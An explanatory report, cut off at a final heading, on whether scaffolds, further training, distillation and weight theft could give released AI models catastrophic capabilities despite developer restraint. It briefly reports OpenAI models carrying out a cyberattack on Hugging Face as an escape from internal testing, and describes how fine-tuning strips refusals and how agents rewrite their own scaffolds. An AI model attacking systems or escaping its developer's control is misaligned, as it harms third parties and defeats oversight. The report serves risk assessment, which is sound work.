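# Scaffolding, Diffusion and the Limits of Developer Restraint: Could a Released AI System Gain a Catastrophic Capability?

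## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

AI companies sometimes delay training a more powerful model, decline to release one they have finished, or keep a method secret. Writers on AI safety call such a choice restraint. Researchers disagree about whether restraint by the leading companies can keep a catastrophically dangerous AI system from coming into existence. One argument is that it may not, because people can make a model more capable after its release, the means of building better models spread, and a company that stops cannot make the others stop.

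### Models, weights and scaffolds

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-initiated survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training is a smaller job, in which the developer trains the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or rewards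 good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely during post-training, and further training can undo this.

At the end of training, the developer has a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and the necessary hardware can run, copy and alter the model.

On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper models without changing its weights. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI, gives some simple examples. A language model's training data stop at some date, but it can answer a question about today's weather if software lets it call an outside service. Other software puts the model in a loop, where it sees the result of its last action and writes its own next prompt, as AutoGPT did with OpenAI's GPT-4. A scaffold can also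 set several copies of a model to work on one problem, with one proposing ideas and another criticising them. People usually call the combination of a model and its scaffold an agent when it can pursue a goal over many steps.

Scaffolds and fine-tuning are both post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model's performance at small cost after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys these techniques and compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Where an enhancement needed fine-tuning, the computing cost was typically below 1% of that of the original training, which makes it affordable to many organisations beyond the few that can pay for a frontier training run.

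### How a model reaches other people

Developers sell the public access to most commercial models. The customer sends a request, and the developer runs the model on its own computers, where the weights stay. The developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for all customers at once, or close an account. Customers can still build their own scaffolds around the service, and some developers also let them fine-tune the model through it.

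An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Universities and small companies benefit greatly because they can study and adapt a model they could never have afforded to train, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the release is irreversible. A hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already stored. The developer cannot see how those people use the model or make them install a fix, and they can remove its safeguards much more easily than a customer with paid access could.

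Theft is the remaining route. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security firm Irregular, summarises a study that the firm's chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND. The team counted 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security against them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story from December 2026 that puts both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not to reliably stop skilled government hackers. The rating comes from two unnamed people, so it deserves some caution. The companies do seem to take the threat seriously, though. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described their recruitment of intelligence staff about ten days earlier. A thief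 who gets the weights has everything that a downloader of an open-weight model has, and if the thief publishes them, everyone else has it too.

A model can also do damage without any of this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts this as an escape from internal testing. The argument here is about models that other people can use, hold or build, and does not cover how a developer controls its own systems.

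### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic capability is the ability to cause, or decisively help someone cause, mass death or damage on a national or global scale. A model that only repeats what any good library holds does not help decisively, even if the subject is alarming. Harms on a smaller scale do not qualify either, even when they are serious. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which can ruin victims' lives, but evidence of these harms does little to show that a model could help kill thousands.

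Legislators have set the bar lower. In SB 53, a law of September 2025, California defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

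- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

The Californian law leaves out information that a model repeats from public sources. Even so, one bad industrial accident can injure more than 50 people, so an event could meet the law's test and still fall far short of a national disaster.

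Developers also set their own capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a version of OpenAI's framework that distinguishes a "High" capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from a "Critical" one, which could open unprecedented new pathways. The framework calls for safeguards and security controls at "High", and for a halt to further development at "Critical" until much stricter standards are in place. This distinction is useful when reading test results, because many tests show that a model gives some help with a dangerous task, and that help may be far from decisive.

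### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can make a finished model more capable after its release.
2. Some public model is, or soon will be, close enough to a catastrophic capability for such additions to matter.
3. The means of building stronger models spread and get cheaper.
4. Restraint binds only those who exercise it.

Therefore a dangerous system can appear despite earlier restraint.

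The premises support the conclusion by two separate routes. The first combines the claims about enhancement (1) and closeness (2), and concerns models that already exist. The second combines the claims about spread (3) and the reach of restraint (4), and concerns models that somebody else has yet to build. Either pair would be enough if true in a strong form. The conclusion is only that a dangerous system *can* appear. Showing that one will appear, or will appear soon, would also require claims about rates and timing.

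Hardly anybody disputes that enhancement works, though how much it adds is still an open question. It is much harder to establish that a released model is close to a catastrophic capability. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to the same international survey, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Together, these findings suggest that some downloadable model may now be close to such a capability. But the developers did not know whether their models would give novices this help, and models with similar benchmark scores may not be equally useful in a laboratory. How close a model is also depends on the catastrophe. The survey's experts judged, on evidence from before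 December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently.

Capabilities can spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires only paid access. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since late 2024, and of saving much time and money by doing so. Know-how also spreads. Researchers at RAND found that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are distributed, although they think companies can do a lot to protect them. California's legislators also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant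 catastrophic risk in future.

The claim that restraint binds only the restrained is nearly a truism for a single company. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A developer that slows down while it is ahead has only as much time as its lead gives it, and one that drops out of the race leaves the others to pose the risk it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that algorithmic progress is harder to monitor than chips, so computing power not covered by the restraint becomes more potent as methods improve. Restraint can still be useful, because laws and treaties can extend it to more actors. That possibility was part of the debate in September 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI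 slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

### Three events that go by one name

People who say that "a more powerful model will emerge" may mean any of three events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Somebody may put an old model in a new scaffold, which is the software around the model. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the right test is to compare the same model's results on the same tasks with different scaffolds. A user needs only paid access to put a model in a new scaffold, and if the model is hosted, the developer can respond by cutting that user off. Laws that sort models by training compute tend to miss this kind of change. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that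 total, but a scaffold adds nothing to it. BlueDot argues more generally that scaffolds make training compute a less useful proxy for capability.

Someone may also train an old model further. This changes the weights, so it requires access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service. The evidence is easy to misread because further training can either remove a model's refusals, exposing an ability it already had, or teach it something it could not do before. Both may make the model more dangerous, but only new learning makes it more capable. A fair experiment therefore starts with a version that already answers every question without refusing, and its published results include the cost of the extra training.

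The last possibility is that another developer builds a new model. Scaffold experiments provide no evidence about this. It depends on how far followers trail the leaders, how fast the cost of matching a given result falls, and who has enough chips, money and skilled people to take advantage of that fall. This possibility overlaps slightly with further training, because a follower can fine-tune an open-weight model on the outputs of a closed one. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and the result is partly an old model with more training and partly a copy of someone else's work.

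### Karnofsky's statement of 2023

Karnofsky (2023) gave an early and careful version of the worry about existing models in *We're Not Ready*, a post of 27 October. He thought it hard to rule out that a modest scale-up from the best models of the day, or better post-training enhancements, could lead to models that pose catastrophic risks. His examples of enhancements were better fine-tuning methods and datasets, new tools and plugins, and new ways of drawing out step-by-step reasoning. Holden Karnofsky was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

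He then considered in *We're Not Ready* what would follow if thieves took a model's weights and spread them widely. Nobody could then confidently exclude the possibility of the model "becoming more dangerous later via post-training enhancements". From this he inferred that training models even slightly bigger than the existing ones added to the risk. The inference depends on a thief being able to keep the weights and wait for better tools than those the developer had when testing the model. A few weeks later, Davidson and colleagues proposed a related "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that looks hazardous.

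People sometimes overstate Karnofsky's claim. By saying "hard to rule out", he put the burden of proof on the developer, but he did not estimate how likely a 2023 model was to become catastrophic. He also did not conclude that holding back is futile. He wrote that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, covering hardware and algorithms as well as large training runs, and that he was much less sure about a "partial pause" that bound only some countries or methods.

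### What a critic has to deny

The argument has two routes to its conclusion, so refuting one premise leaves the other route open. A critic can reject the route through existing models by holding that enhancements add too little, or that public models are too far from a catastrophic capability for the additions to matter. A critic can reject the route through new models by holding that followers could not make further progress without the leaders, or by showing that governments can extend restraint to everyone with the means to build such a model. The first of these objections has some force. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot directly produce a model better than the best existing one, and if the leaders stop before anyone has a catastrophic capability, their imitators may catch up and then stop improving. The premise about spread therefore has to cover the means of going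 further, which evidence that followers can copy existing models does not establish.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the critic danielms (2026) attempts the first part of each reply, arguing that current open-weight models are too weak to start improving themselves recursively, that developers behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it, and that the gap is probably widening. The post discloses that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is fairly strong on runaway self-improvement, but it does not apply to an attacker who wants help with a pathogen or a power grid, because that attacker needs no research programme and far less computing power. The post also says that companies will not regulate themselves and that an outside authority must stop frontier development, so it does not defend voluntary restraint.

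Some critics accept that the capability may appear but deny that a catastrophe would follow, because an attacker would still need materials, practical skill and a target with poor defences. The argument's conclusion would then still hold, but it would matter much less. Others accept the whole argument and still favour restraint. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary success in slowing AI development can make a significant difference, provided people use the time to make the next systems safer.

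## How much can scaffolding add to a finished model?

The argument that existing models could gain a catastrophic capability fails if enhancements add too little to matter. Scaffolds are a good enhancement to examine because so many people can build them. How much they add depends heavily on the baseline. Letting a model use tools and see the results of its actions can greatly improve its performance. More elaborate scaffolding adds little beyond that for recent models, at least in coding and machine learning, where most of the experiments have been done.

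### What a scaffold does

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, describes a scaffold (or "harness") as controlling what the model sees, how the computer carries out the model's actions, and when the run stops.

Suppose a user wants to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with a short plan and a tool call, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. This loop continues until the model marks the job as finished or the budget runs out.

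The loop helps because it lets a model fix code that crashes, which the model can't do when it has to answer in one go. It stops helping when the whole approach is wrong and the error messages don't reveal it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents whose job was to train other models. Agents that used more tokens got better results on easier tasks, but on harder ones they used the extra tokens to refine the strategy they had started with.

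A scaffold can also give a model memory. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend any earlier text the model needs, and each model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A scaffold can save notes to a file or replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, so the work can continue past that limit. Summaries lose details, though, and models that can read a million tokens at once need them less often.

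A scaffold can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks. Most of the agents failed on 23 tasks, and there was at least one task that all 30 failed.

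Making many attempts also helps little without a way to recognise the right one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models answer repeatedly raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the software told them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure is a generous estimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Programmers can check answers with tests and mathematicians can use proof checkers, but finding out whether a laboratory procedure works usually requires trying it.

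Finally, a scaffold can divide the work among several copies of a model. This saves time when the parts are separate, but the copies have to coordinate. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on machine-learning competitions, with the same model, machine and 24-hour limit throughout. A single agent won a medal 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when they encouraged the agent to delegate to helpers, 52.4% with three independent copies, and 33.3% with three copies that could send each other messages. Only the last drop is clearly larger than statistical noise. The three copies had to share one machine, so a team with more hardware might do better.

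### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
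4. Divide C′ by C.

They searched published results for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, and ran no experiments themselves. Such a comparison usually gives only a lower bound on how much the enhancement adds.

One clear example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP), about 20.7 times the 1.5 × 10^22 used to train Toolformer's base model, so the gain is more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. But on other question-answering tests the same method gives a gain of more than 7, and on translation Toolformer gained nothing even though it had a translation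 tool.

The survey sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
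| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | a second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost. Several of these methods change the weights, so the range does not describe scaffolds alone. LATS, the best example of a pure scaffold, enabled GPT-3.5 to outperform an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems, even though GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train. The scaffold generated five options at each of up to eight steps and called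 the model twice for each option, so each problem could cost up to 80 times as much to run. That is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but one person with one important task could afford it.

The measure has serious weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues point out. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than training compute. Some of the large models in the comparisons were poorly trained for their size, so they were too easy to beat, which inflates the gain. The survey found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on newer models. If extra training barely improves a score, the ratio becomes huge, and one fitted curve for a maths test gave a gain of 1.2 million. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. Finally, combining two enhancements probably doesn't multiply their gains.

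A bare model cannot browse the web or run a program, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require either. The ratio has no meaning for these tasks, and the survey gives no figure for many of the scaffolds it covers.

These numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* still relied on them when it warned that policy may need to anticipate later enhancements. By then developers had started to build one of the most useful enhancements into the models themselves. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at around 10 on maths and science tests. For Anthropic's Claude, about half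 the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking at run time. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model was based on.

### Same model, different scaffold

More recent work mostly drops the conversion into training compute. Researchers hold the model fixed, change the scaffold and compare the scores.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected such comparisons to argue that the scaffold often matters more than the choice of model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, includes some comparisons for older models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) used software to propose ten new scaffolds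 for a model that works through a computer's command line.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | software repair | 33.6% | 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
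| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.0% | 70.8% | *Task-CoEvolve* |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

These differences compare a weak scaffold with a strong one, so they don't measure how much a future scaffold could add. For a released model, the important question is how far a new scaffold could improve on the best one that existed when the developer tested the model. The DeepSeek row is the most informative on this question because the 70.8% came from the scaffold the search started from, and none of the ten candidates beat it.

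The claim that scaffolds matter more than models also applies only to models of similar ability. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro under one standard scaffold, so the 9.5-point change in Claude Opus 4.5's score from switching scaffolds was larger than any gap between them.

Some of the differences are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point swing for GPT-4o, which is four tasks out of 15. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. This matters for safety because an attacker may need the model to succeed at only one particular task.

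The most careful recent comparison is by Brilliantov and colleagues. They started with a model that could only write text, while outside software ran its code and reported any errors. Giving the model direct access to files and a command line produced the largest improvement they measured, and even a fairly weak model benefited. They then tried four ways of organising the search for better solutions and found no significant differences between them.

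They also compared a single plain session with four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best published scaffold won them in 47.1%. Model time cost about $12 per run for the plain session and about $2 for one of the scaffolds, but renting the hardware for a day cost between $24 and $85 either way. The researchers designed the plain session themselves, so they may have tuned it better than the published scaffolds, although they did fix bugs in those.

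Extra compute at run time can improve a model's results even without a more complex scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues kept one simple scaffold and raised the number of tokens that six models could use. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 points on average, though the test had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a token budget about 78 times the usual one added 11.9 points. But nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and a budget hundreds of times the usual size added equally little on a medical test. Extra compute seems to help most where a model can search, check and revise.

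### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

A scaffold is ordinary code, and current models write code well, so a model can improve its own scaffold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces how research moved from programs that search for better agents to agents that edit their own code. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-agent, which starts with a minimal scaffold and extends it while working on a task.

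The early versions were expensive, but they cost far less than training a large model. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly modifies itself, tests the result and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. One full run on a software benchmark cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for simpler versions of the method. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of the compute used to train GPT-4 at about $50 million. The cost of running these agents is falling. Most of the time goes into testing each modification, so Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, had a language model compare the candidates first and ran full tests only on the promising ones. Their system outperformed earlier ones on a coding benchmark while using less computing time and money.

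Some of these searches have beaten human engineers. GPT-5.4's rise from 69.7% to 77.0% in the table above came from software that evolved the scaffold automatically. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that automatically discovered scaffolds outperform hand-built ones on command-line tasks, and that in maths they also helped models the search had never used. This matters because someone could use a new, strong model to design a scaffold for an old one whose weights are already public. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models improve another agent's scaffold, and found clear differences between most of the models it compared.

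None of these experiments shows unlimited improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez argues that each round of self-revision gains less than the last as long as the agent can choose only from a fixed range of changes, but that rewriting the scaffold could widen that range without retraining the model. Even on this view, a frozen model eventually reaches a ceiling. The paper proposes an experiment to test the idea but does not run it.

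### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

If the original training run sets a ceiling on how good a model can become, a regulator could use the size of that run to estimate roughly how much danger to expect later. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (February 2026) looked for such a ceiling in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used the scores of about 7,000 models on six tests to find how well the best models performed after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute.

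They drew the ceiling at the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with the same pretraining compute exceed. As compute grows, it follows an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the ceiling is about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition maths.

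To see whether the ceiling would last, they fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. It held on four of the six tests, where the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the predicted share. On the maths test, the ceiling kept rising. They then evaluated 2,400 more open-weight models released up to March 2026, and the old ceiling again mostly held, with maths as the main exception. The improvement in maths came mostly from models with a lot of pretraining compute.

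This is fairly good evidence against the idea that enough clever post-training can make any older model as good as the newest one. But the ceiling applies to the methods people were using at the time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say a new kind of training recipe could lift it, and in maths it has already moved. Their tests also use questions and instructions, not long tasks for agents with tools. A scaffold that lets a model look up facts could raise its score on a knowledge test well above what its weights alone allow.

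### Is the ability already in the model?

A scaffold can make a released model more dangerous even though it does not change the weights. It can reveal a hidden ability, which is then as dangerous as an obvious one, and it can supply things that were never in the weights, such as a search engine or a specialised scientific program. The main objection to worrying about scaffolds is that they only draw out ability the model already has, and that newer models need less help. The first claim is nearly true by definition, and it matters in practice because a thorough tester has a chance of finding a hidden ability before release.

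Coding results strongly suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but about four for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Upgrading the model also helped more than upgrading the scaffold. In a scaffold where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%, Opus 4 scored 73.2%, while the best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score only to 53.6%. So a user who wants the most capable system will usually do better to switch to a newer model than to keep improving the scaffold around an old one.

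Part of the narrowing may come from the tests, since a model that already solves 97% of the tasks has little left to gain. But that can't explain all of it, because Brilliantov and colleagues repeated their comparison on open scientific problems where the plain session matched or beat the best published result on only about a quarter of tasks, and the elaborate scaffolds still gave no significant advantage. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also benefit less from splitting a budget across ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models in the study did slightly worse that way than with one long attempt.

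Two findings count against this. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports differences of 20 points or more between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 on command-line tasks, so a recent model can still depend heavily on its scaffold. Newer models also often make better use of a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as they used more tokens. Larger budgets may therefore be becoming more useful, even as the scaffold's machinery becomes less so.

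The objection therefore weakens the case for a large jump from scaffolding alone, especially for a model that already has tools and plenty of time. It applies less to older or smaller models, which can still benefit from a workflow designed by someone else, but those models also start further from any catastrophic capability.

### Scaffolds that do not exist yet

A developer can test a model only with the scaffolds available before release. A tester who used only a chat window would have missed the largest gain that Brilliantov and colleagues measured. Nobody knows whether later scaffolds will produce another gain of that size, and experiments showing that today's elaborate scaffolds add little cannot rule one out.

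Testers may not even reach the limits of the scaffolds they have. In the hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A test with a smaller token budget would have understated what a patient, well-funded attacker could get from the same model. The paper recommends that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single score.

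Davidson and colleagues similarly advised developers in 2023 to test with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, which developers can create by, for example, setting a low bar for success. Anthropic's policy that year counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and the threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks.

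It is hard to say how large the buffer should be. Eli and Joel, working for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to forecast how gains from enhancements would grow over time, but they produced only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and experiments using tests that bear directly on dangerous capabilities. Developers' plans are often vague about this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. That framework did at least mention that AI systems might discover new enhancements themselves.

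The lack of a forecast matters most for open-weight models, because their developers have to get the buffer right the first time.

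## How much can outsiders add by training a released model further?

Unlike a scaffold, further training changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model things it had not learned when its developer tested it. An outside company recently used it to raise the coding scores of strong open-weight models by 4 to 12 percentage points. Developers have tried to limit what outsiders could add in dangerous subjects, mainly by leaving material out of the training data. This seems to work better for specialised facts than for hacking, which depends heavily on general skill with code.

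### What the weights permit

When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own computers. The developer can read the examples, refuse the job or delete the copy later. But anyone who has the weights can train the model on any data without permission, so training that makes a model refuse harmful requests does not reliably survive once other people have them.

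Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's style, and training on much larger datasets can deepen its knowledge of a subject. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the software company Cursor did the larger kind of training on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor first continued pretraining on code-heavy data, then used reinforcement learning. The better the model predicted text after the first stage, the better it performed after the second.

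Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, but no worked solutions. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which describes a coding model built on Moonshot's later Kimi K3, gives the reward for one attempt as

R = S − λC

Here S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of running it, and λ is the weight on that cost. This suits programming because a computer can run the tests. It is much harder to use where only a laboratory experiment can show whether an answer is right.

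A trainer can also combine the skills of several models. To make Kimi K3, Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject and effort level, then trained a single model to reproduce what all the experts did. An outsider could use other open-weight models as the teachers. This is a form of distillation, and it requires the weights of only the model being trained.

### What it costs

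Fine-tuning can use far less than the 1% of training compute that Davidson and colleagues gave as a typical upper limit. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small models on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach them a new subject with about 305 million, roughly 0.06% as many. This further training took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

The largest efforts use much more compute. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute, nearly six times as much as all the training that came before. "Post-training" can therefore range from a weekend's work on two chips to a project that uses more compute than training the original model did.

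Larger models are also harder to train further. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Ten H200 chips don't have enough memory to hold them along with the working space that training needs. Cognition spread its training of an earlier model over computer clusters on three continents. Anyone may download the strongest open-weight models, but only a company, a government or a rich and skilled group could train them much further. Far more people could train small models, but those are less capable to begin with.

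### How much outsiders have added

In 2026, Cognition further trained two Moonshot models that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the first model, and Cognition's September post reports those for the second.

| Coding test | Kimi K2.7 Code | After Cognition's training (SWE-1.7) | Kimi K3 | After Cognition's training (SWE-2) |
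|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

Pan and colleagues argue that these gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", and the gains do show that a model can still improve after its developer's own reinforcement learning. But Kimi K3 as released beat SWE-1.7 on both tests, so somebody who waited for Moonshot's next model would have done better than somebody who used the improved old one. The same pattern held for scaffolds.

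Moonshot itself then improved Kimi K3 much more than Cognition had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, on which Cognition had measured K3 at 21.5% and its own SWE-2 at 27.3%. The companies ran their tests separately but got almost the same score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57.9% and 58.2%), so different testing conditions probably don't explain such a large gap. Moonshot had its own data and knew the model better than any outsider. Still, it started from weights that the public could download, and anyone judging from Cognition's run alone would have badly underestimated how much further training could improve them.

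Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new abilities or draws out ones it already had. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, takes the second view. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team makes its car much faster while keeping the same engine and chassis. In one example, a small open model's average score on several tests rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same. The essay accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but argues that drawing out existing ones is far more efficient. If so, a weak base model limits what an outsider can achieve. That limit is less reassuring when the base model is strong, because nobody knows how to list all the abilities that better training might draw out.

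### OpenAI's worst-case test

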